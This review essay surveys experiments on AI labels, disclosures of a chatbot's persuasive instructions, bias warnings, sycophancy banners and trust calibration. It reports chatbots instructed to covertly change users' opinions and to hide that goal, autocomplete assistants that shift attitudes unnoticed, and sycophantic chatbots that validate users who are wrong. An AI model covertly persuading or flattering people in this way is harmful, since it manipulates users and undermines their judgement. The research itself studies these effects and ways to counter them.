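Companies could spare users much of this guesswork by telling them about a system's design in advance. Such a disclosure can take at least four forms:

- This is an AI.
- This item is sponsored.
- This system may be biased.
- This system has instructions to persuade you of the following position.

People who call for transparency may mean any of these, but users learn something different from each. Someone who knows they are talking to a machine still doesn't know whose interests it serves. A "Sponsored" label shows who benefits from a purchase, but not how the chatbot will describe the alternatives. A warning about bias may recommend caution without identifying the claims that need it. Only the message about instructions states the conclusion the chatbot is supposed to lead users to.

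Salvi and colleagues tested sponsorship labels in their book experiment and found no clear effect on what people chose. Other researchers have tested the remaining three messages, with mixed results.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and then rated the policy again. The study presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, with instructions to persuade people through facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

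Participants in the control group saw an ordinary chat window. The second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a notice that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. They had to wait ten seconds before continuing, and banners around the chat repeated the label throughout.

The third group saw the same card with a highlighted box that warned, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and stated the position the chatbot would argue for. The card also disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, and quoted part of them. The chatbot could not adapt to these additions because its server never received information about which group a participant was in.

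| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average rise in support for the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made practically no difference. A small study can miss a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided beforehand to call the label ineffective only if the data ruled out any change larger than 3.7 points. After they adjusted for people's initial attitudes, the difference between the first two groups was 0.06 points, and the data ruled out any difference much larger than 2 points.

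Disclosing the intent cut the shift by about half compared with the label alone, a reduction of 6.8 points. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. Text-detection software flagged 92 participants as having probably used AI for some of their own writing, and the effect was slightly larger when they were excluded.

Even so, people who had read that the chatbot was trying to change their minds moved 6.3 points towards its position. Some may have skimmed the card. Afterwards, 79.1% of this group remembered the disclosure of intent, while 1.4% of the label-only group remembered one that they had never seen. If the disclosure affected only the people who remembered it, dividing its average effect by the difference in recall gives its effect on them. In the version of the analysis that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used for this, the average effect was 6.66 points:

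6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points

The assumption is questionable, because someone could have been more careful during the conversation and still forgotten the card by the end of the survey.

### How people resisted

Compared with the AI label alone, the disclosure of intent made participants more aware that someone was trying to influence them (their "persuasion knowledge"), by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them (by 0.62 points) and reported arguing against it more in their heads (by 0.49 points). They felt 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale.

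Anger rose by only 0.13 points out of seven, which was not statistically significant. The 0.15-point difference from the control group was just significant, but average anger stayed below 2 in every group. Reactance often includes anger, whereas these participants seem to have resisted mainly by looking for flaws in the arguments. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than the control group. We can't be sure that the counterarguments caused the smaller shift, because participants reported them only after giving their final opinion of the policy.

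People who knew what the chatbot was meant to do considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, while the AI label had no such effect. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions would therefore make a campaign both less persuasive and less popular, which gives it two reasons not to disclose them.

The AI label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, including people who had seen no label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI. In the control group, 29.5% remembered seeing an AI label even though they had not been shown one. Poor visibility doesn't explain the failure, since 97.8% of the people shown the label remembered it.

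The experiment doesn't show which part of the longer disclosure mattered. People learned the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal all at once, and the secrecy alone might have put them on guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier study, and required everyone to complete two rounds. In a real campaign, some people would close the window after reading such a card, so the chatbot wouldn't influence them at all.

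### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after the experiment ended. Its first paragraph requires companies that provide chatbots, and other AI systems meant to interact directly with people, to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The Act as adopted in 2024 makes an exception where this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Article 50 does not specify an interface, so a company may use something much less prominent than the card and banners in the experiment.

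A company can meet this duty without disclosing what it has instructed the chatbot to do. It need not say in the notice that the chatbot favours certain products, argues for a certain policy or comes from a model whose training rewarded long conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr contrast this with another EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and their sponsors to be named. If the advertiser used personal data to target people, the main targeting criteria must also be explained. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying its approach to them by adding a disclosure of intent to the AI label.

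The experiment's results are not a reason to abolish the label. Almost all the participants recognized the chatbot anyway, perhaps from its polished style, but a convincing voice on the telephone might fool more people. People may also want to know whether they are talking to a machine even if the answer wouldn't change their opinion of a policy.

### AI labels on texts and pictures

A label might reduce persuasion if it told people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. In the group without a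 label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message.

The AI label gave many people new information, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. But it did not make the message less persuasive overall. Support for the policies moved by 9.74 points on average across the experiment, and the AI label changed this by a non-significant 0.11 points compared with no label. The AI label reduced persuasion compared with the human label only among older participants.

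The label "expert AI model" might have had a larger effect if it had said only "AI", because calling the model an expert recommends it. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, and their results reflect attitudes to AI in 2024.

AI labels reduce belief in misleading pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts containing images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. In the first, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label calling the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. The AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

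The difference between pictures and arguments makes sense because a photograph of an event loses most of its value as evidence if a computer generated it, while an argument for paying student athletes can be equally good whoever wrote it. A label may therefore need to give users new information that also undermines their reason for believing the content.

### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

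Warnings have been much less successful when people use AI to write their own opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, on autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a sentence as someone types.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view" when writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal. The assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The participant could accept the suggestion or keep typing.

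*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. Those who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The assistant also had more influence than the list, so the information in its suggestions can't fully explain the shift.

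In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. People who used the biased assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote unaided did not. Most of the assistant's users did not notice the bias. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

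The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. With 1,097 people divided among the conditions, the experiment might have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

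Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism, and described three possibilities. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from it, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. In the first two cases, a warning about the assistant might do little because people are responding to their own essay, which they have no reason to distrust.

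However, about 30% of the people who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They may have paraphrased the suggestions or been persuaded by reading them. Because people chose whether to accept suggestions, comparing this group with the other participants can't show how much the act of writing contributed to the shift.

### Warnings about bias in other tasks

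*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a general warning was more effective. In one experiment, 198 people sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each picture but was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. Half the participants had read a warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased.

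The warned group misclassified about 17% of these samples while the AI was advising them, compared with about 30% for the other group. The warned group also made fewer such mistakes after the researchers switched the AI off. In a further experiment, however, warned people with the AI still made more mistakes than people working alone.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested persuasion on a political topic. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1 and instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change their minds over three rounds.

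Before the conversation, one group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Another read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A third read a similar warning that included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party, and details of Altman's political donations or statements. The rest received no warning.

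Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning about the opposing party reduced this drop by 23%, and the version with Altman reduced it by 28%. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, reports that the general warning changed the result by 0.017 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

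### Why some messages work and others don't

These results might depend on how specific the message is, whether it tells users something new, and whether the AI influences them through arguments or through their own writing. The table compares the experiments on these points.

| What people were told | New to most of them? | Source of influence | Did the influence fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No | Arguments in a chat | No |
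| It has instructions to argue for this position (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Partly | Arguments in a chat | Yes, by about half |
| An expert AI generated this message (Gallegos and colleagues) | Yes | Written arguments | No |
| AI may be biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Unclear | Arguments in a chat | No |
| This AI leans towards the party you oppose (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Probably | Arguments in a chat | Yes, by 23% to 28% |
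| This assistant is biased (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Yes | Suggestions while writing | No |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes (Vicente and Matute) | Unclear | Advice that people could check | Yes |

Of the features that might make a warning effective, specificity has the most support. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested general and specific warnings with the same chatbot and topics, and only the specific ones worked. But the specific warnings also linked ChatGPT to a party that participants disliked, and that dislike may have mattered more than the detail. People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, as partisans often do when they defend their side. Specificity also isn't always enough, since Salvi and colleagues' labels identified each sponsored book and made little difference.

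Vicente and Matute found that a general warning can also work. Their participants could see which colour was more common if they looked carefully, so they needed only a reason to look again. A person who becomes suspicious of ChatGPT on a question like rent control has no equally quick way to find its mistake. Knowing what the chatbot is designed to achieve may partly make up for this, because people then know which claims to question.

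A lack of novelty explains why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label failed, but novelty alone can't make a label or warning work. Gallegos and colleagues told people something most of them didn't know, and it made no difference. The warnings about the writing assistant should also have been news to most users, who did not notice the bias on their own. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw no disclosure still averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on persuasion knowledge afterwards, so many had already sensed that the chatbot was trying to influence them.

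The third explanation is that warnings work against arguments but not against influence through a person's own writing. Readers who know a chatbot's aim can reject its claims one at a time, but people who have written a biased paragraph may regard its opinion as their own. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' results fit this explanation. However, general warnings about bias also failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's conversations, where nobody was using autocomplete, so the warnings about the writing assistant may simply have given people too little to act on.

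None of these experiments varied the three factors separately. To do so, researchers could have a chatbot and a writing assistant promote the same position, and show some users of each a general warning and others the exact instructions. They would also need to ask participants beforehand what they suspected, to find out whether what they were told was new to them. If the exact instructions protected people from the chatbot but not from the writing assistant, the third explanation would be much more convincing. Williams-Ceci suggested another possibility to Dolan, that warnings might need to appear next to the biased suggestions as people write.

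### False, routine and indiscriminate disclosures

A disclosure of intent is reliable only if the company describes its intentions accurately. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show participants the real instructions because they had set up the chatbot themselves. But a company might describe a sales assistant as neutral, and users who believed it could be less careful than if they had read nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

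An honest disclosure can also be incomplete. Users can't learn from a system prompt which habits a model acquired in training, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Disclosing instructions is therefore more useful against a campaign that relies on instructing a chatbot what to promote than against sycophancy that came from training.

Users may also stop paying attention to such cards if they see them every day, as they do with cookie notices. Participants in the experiment saw the card once, in a paid study that made them wait ten seconds. Repeated disclosures might instead teach people to recognize the tactics, but a single conversation can't show which effect would be stronger. Warnings that appear on every product also can't help users tell a neutral chatbot from a biased one. A disclosure would be more informative if the law required it only when a chatbot has instructions to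 promote a particular position or product.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it can weaken good arguments as well as bad ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made ChatGPT less effective at correcting mistakes, even though it had instructions to be truthful. Among people who had strongly held their mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. Participants also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Labels on news can have a similar effect. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

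How much this matters depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose it moves people 12 points towards its position whether or not the position is correct, and a disclosure always halves the shift. If the chatbot is right in 80% of conversations, it moves people towards the truth by an average of

0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 12 = 7.2 points

When the chatbot is usually right, the disclosure reduces the average shift toward the truth to 3.6 points, so people end up worse informed than they would be without it. If the chatbot is right only 30% of the time, it moves people an average of 4.8 points away from the truth, and the disclosure reduces that shift to 2.4 points. In this simplified example, disclosure improves people's beliefs only if the chatbot is wrong more than half the time.

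Persuasive chatbots are wrong often enough for this to be a concern. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that study, 62% of GPT-4o's factual claims were accurate when it was instructed to persuade people with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. These figures don't measure how often its overall position was right, and many policy questions have no single correct answer. People may also be entitled to know that a campaign is trying to influence them, even if its arguments are good.

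Ideally, a warning would make people reject bad advice and still accept good advice. Vicente and Matute came close to this in an experiment with 175 students. Those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed its biased advice less often than students who read nothing about its accuracy, and they did just as well on samples where the AI was right. But the students could check each recommendation by looking at the picture of the sample. For a warning to work as selectively in a conversation about policy, people would need a similar way to check the chatbot's claims, such as reliable sources they can read.

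## Whether explaining a system's design makes trust more accurate

Most of the warnings that worked made people more careful about everything the AI told them. An explanation of how the system works could do better if it helped people decide which answers to doubt. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue that people who don't understand a system have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. They want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal.

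To test whether explanations make trust more accurate, researchers have to measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). People who trust a system less will usually accept less wrong advice, but they may also reject more correct advice.

### Why lower trust can lead to worse decisions

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Rejecting the other 4 wrong answers is also correct, so the user makes 76 + 4 = 80 correct decisions. The user then reads an explanation of how chatbots make mistakes. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways the explanation might affect the user's decisions.

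| | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 76 | 16 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Afterwards, if the user doubts everything more | 57 | 12 | 57 + 8 = 65 |
| Afterwards, if the user gets better at spotting errors | 74 | 6 | 74 + 14 = 88 |

Either way, the user accepts fewer answers than before (69 or 80, down from 92), and a questionnaire would probably record a fall in trust. But general suspicion makes the user's decisions worse, while becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones improves them, so lower trust is not necessarily better calibrated.

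General suspicion can still be sensible when accepting a wrong answer is very harmful. In the example, it makes the user reject 19 more right answers to avoid four wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.75 times (19/4) as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of advice about the dose of a medicine, but probably not of a dinner recipe.

*d′* from signal detection theory can summarize both kinds of mistake in one number, if we treat accepting a right answer as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. The user starts with a *d′* of 0.80, which falls to 0.31 with general suspicion but rises to 1.96 with better discrimination. Researchers can also ask people how confident they are. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they are 70% sure of should be right.

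A user who agrees with a chatbot may not be relying on it, because they may have known the answer already. To account for this, Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort images twice, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Before the second round, the researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice.

The instruction made little difference. The sceptical group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. In the main analysis, which accounted for how well people had done alone, the sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice. Any reduction in the harm from wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

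Peters and Scharlau also asked participants how much they trusted the AI. Participants who trusted it more tended to gain more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lose more from wrong advice (−0.39). A trust score alone therefore can't show whether someone is using a system well.

### Earlier experiments with explanations

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course who graded one another's work. An algorithm then adjusted the grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read an explanation of how the adjustment worked. But when Kizilcec gave students still more information, including the original grades, trust fell again. The study did not compare students' trust with the accuracy of the grades, so it does not show which students were right to trust the algorithm.

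*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) also measured decisions. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated each estimate from features such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimate for a new apartment, but no better at following it when it was useful. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them.

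Short training has also had uneven effects. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave people brief tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. Some tutorials reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, but people who were bad at it relied on the model as before. This may be because tutorials mainly give people a reason to check the model, which helps only those who can recognize a mistake.

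### Teaching people how chatbots work

A language model's answer is harder to check than a price estimate because the model can argue fluently for a wrong answer. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian secondary school students eight maths puzzles with solutions from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text that explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its limitations and gave advice on using it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

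The students who read the explanation accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1%, and this difference was statistically significant. Because half the solutions were right, we can average the two kinds of correct decision:

- with the explanation: (63.2% + 51.3%) / 2 ≈ 57%
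- without it: (80.9% + 44.1%) / 2 ≈ 63%

This resembles the general suspicion in the invented example. The study is too small to show that explanations make decisions worse, but it found no sign that this explanation improved them. The students who read it still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works.

One reason may be that the explanation applied equally to every solution. ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text whether it is right or wrong, so knowing this doesn't help a student decide which puzzle to check. Students also had to correct the mistakes they noticed, and when those in either group rejected a wrong solution, they found the right one themselves only about a third of the time.

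Longer, more practical teaching has produced better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

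| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop pupils rejected more of the poor prompts without rejecting significantly more of the good ones. If accepting a good prompt counts as a hit and accepting a poor one as a false alarm, the group averages imply a *d′* of about 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it. The workshop pupils also scored modestly higher on the science problems.

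Of these results, this one comes closest to showing better discrimination, but it is tentative. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop's effect on poor prompts was not significantly larger than its effect on good ones. And the pupils were choosing prompts, which is easier to practise than finding an error in a persuasive answer.

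People can also learn from experience if they find out when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer after each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted how much they relied on the model to match its accuracy. Everyday users seldom get such prompt corrections. They may not discover for years that financial advice was bad, and nobody may ever establish who was right in a quarrel.

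### Explaining sycophancy

Sycophancy makes this problem worse because the chatbot's answer depends partly on what the user already believes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 adults to rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discuss their ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. People who started with a worse ranking also got worse advice.

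Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism. The other group learned general tips for writing prompts. Afterwards, GPT-4o was less likely to copy the first group's mistakes at the same position in the ranking. But how often it included their wrong items anywhere in its list did not change relative to the other group, and their final rankings were no more accurate.

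The group that learned to counter sycophancy may have improved partly because it started with more of this copying, which left more room for improvement. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a model may repeat items simply because they appeared earlier in the conversation. If so, a user who asks for honest criticism may get less flattery but still receive an answer based on their own mistake.

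Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a much shorter explanation in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot instructed to take their side about a real personal conflict. For some participants, a banner above the chat explained that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Another group's banner added that this can harm relationships and wellbeing.

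Both banners made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A third banner, which said only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect on any measure.

The contrast between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The two explanatory banners lowered trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. They lowered people's belief that they were right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, but this was not significant. The data are consistent with a fall of up to about 0.20 in that belief, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had decided in advance would be worth detecting, so a small benefit is still possible.

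The experiment also tested only whether the banners reduce misplaced trust, because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Some people in a conflict are in the right, and the banners might make them dismiss support they deserve. To find out, researchers would have to show the banners above an impartial chatbot as well.

Users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic might still be misled by it, even if they reason perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule while talking to a chatbot that sometimes just agrees with them. Some of these users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. They became confident in a false belief much less often than users who did not know, but some still did.

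When the chatbot was extremely sycophantic, the simulated users who knew about sycophancy soon noticed and stopped believing it. With no reliable source of information, they remained about 50% sure of the claim they were discussing. Knowing about sycophancy can protect people from a false belief, but they need another source to learn what is true. Real users may reason less well than the simulated ones.

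A user who lacks the relevant knowledge may distrust the better chatbot. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* had a mistaken theory about why a machine-learning model was performing badly. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly suggested that the model had learned its training data too closely. The participant kept their own theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. They would not have learned which theory was right from an explanation of sycophancy.

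### How people say they adjust their trust

Outside experiments, people develop their own rules for what to check. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as plausible facts. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. When asked whether they verified the output, 38% said always, 51% said it depended on the situation and 11% said never.

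Many participants adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would not matter, but only about 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The participant was probably describing how much risk they would accept, and it is reasonable to check a university essay more carefully than trivia even if the chatbot is equally reliable on both. If the figures were meant as estimates of accuracy, they would be poorly calibrated, because an answer does not become more accurate when less depends on it.

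Others checked when an answer seemed strange or illogical, and some called this a gut instinct. Ryser and colleagues recommend using this intuition, although they acknowledge it can mislead. It should work best on subjects people know well, because on an unfamiliar subject a false answer may sound as sensible as a true one, and a true answer may sound strange.

Two participants seem to have lost trust during the survey, after it showed them a single example of a hallucination. One expressed suspicion of AI answers in general, writing that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

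People may check AI output less often than they say they do. Some participants said they always verified the output but also admitted relying on ChatGPT's summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but their results give reason to doubt that 38% of users really check everything.

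### Showing sources and uncertainty

When Ryser and colleagues asked what would help, 20% of participants wanted ChatGPT to cite its sources consistently, and several wanted a score showing how confident it was. Both would give users information about individual answers and might help them decide which to accept.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested confidence information with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the most uncertain words highlighted in red.

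| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

These acceptance rates come from the paper's text, and its results table gives somewhat different ones. No display significantly improved accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. People who saw the diagram followed fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because the diagram seemed to make their own checking unnecessary.

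The scores may have been the main problem. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues kept this flaw to make the test realistic. Displaying uncertainty can help users only if the model is less certain about its wrong answers than its right ones.

More detailed sourcing did not change people's behaviour much either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the papers. It also flags unsupported claims and important points the answer left out. In a study with 26 researchers, participants trusted the AI less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they did not change its text any more when editing it.

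Participants had limited time, and relying on the AI spared them a tiring task. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the text people rewrote, which does not show whether they corrected the right sentences. Someone who fixes one false claim may trust the AI more accurately than someone who rewrites three accurate paragraphs.

### What published design documents can explain

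Some companies also explain their designs in public documents. In May 2024, OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the constitution it uses in training Claude, which sets out the values and character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic also publishes system prompts for its Claude apps.

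These documents can settle some questions that users argue about. A system prompt can confirm that a company told its model to adopt a certain tone. The Model Spec and the constitution can show what a company says it intends, which helps users judge whether a behaviour is deliberate. If a model flatters people although its maker has publicly ruled this out, either the training failed or the company is not following its own document. In both cases, critics can hold the company to what it published.

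A description of how an AI system should behave may not match how it actually behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Reading the Model Spec would not have revealed the training changes that caused the flattery. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as the document describes.

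System prompts have a similar limit. The prompt for OpenAI's Codex included an instruction against mentioning goblins. This was a useful clue that the model had been mentioning them too often, but it did not show where the habit came from or whether the instruction worked.

There seems to be no good evidence that many ordinary users read these documents, or that those who do become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the experiments on explanations described here tested these documents. Their main readers are probably researchers, journalists and developers, who may pass on what they learn. This could put pressure on companies and so benefit other users, even if it doesn't improve anyone's judgement of a particular reply.

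Reading such a document could also make a user's trust less accurate. A user who learns that OpenAI tells its models not to flatter people may conclude that ChatGPT's praise is sincere. Researchers could test this by showing the relevant passage to some users but not others, then having all of them submit good and bad work to a chatbot that praises everything and to one that does not. If the passage makes trust more accurate, the users who read it should give less weight than the others to praise from the first chatbot and still accept praise from the second.

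### Whether understanding removes the magic

Weizenbaum expected a program to stop seeming magical once it was explained, and some modern evidence fits his claim. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe at it, even though they considered it less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did.

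The evidence mostly compares people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it can't show what would happen if someone explained AI to those who knew less. Being willing to use AI is also different from accepting its mistakes. In the 407-person experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the chatbot's competence less but relied on it more. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, AI-literate people overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. AI may have seemed less magical to them, but they may have become too confident in their ability to handle it.

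Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA's rules made the program less impressive, but it also let people predict which remarks would confuse it. Explanations of language models lack this advantage. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a game meant to make language models similarly concrete. Players take the part of a model in training, choose the next piece of text from a list of probabilities and watch an error score fall. This may make the process less mysterious, but a player who understands it still can't predict which of a model's medical answers will be wrong.

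Explaining a chatbot's design may also not make talking to it less comforting. Ibrahim and colleagues warned some users of their sycophantic chatbot, in a banner shown throughout the conversation, that it might agree with them when they were wrong. These users trusted the chatbot less than people who had no banner, but did not feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for. However, the banners were only two or three sentences long, much less than the full explanation Weizenbaum had in mind.
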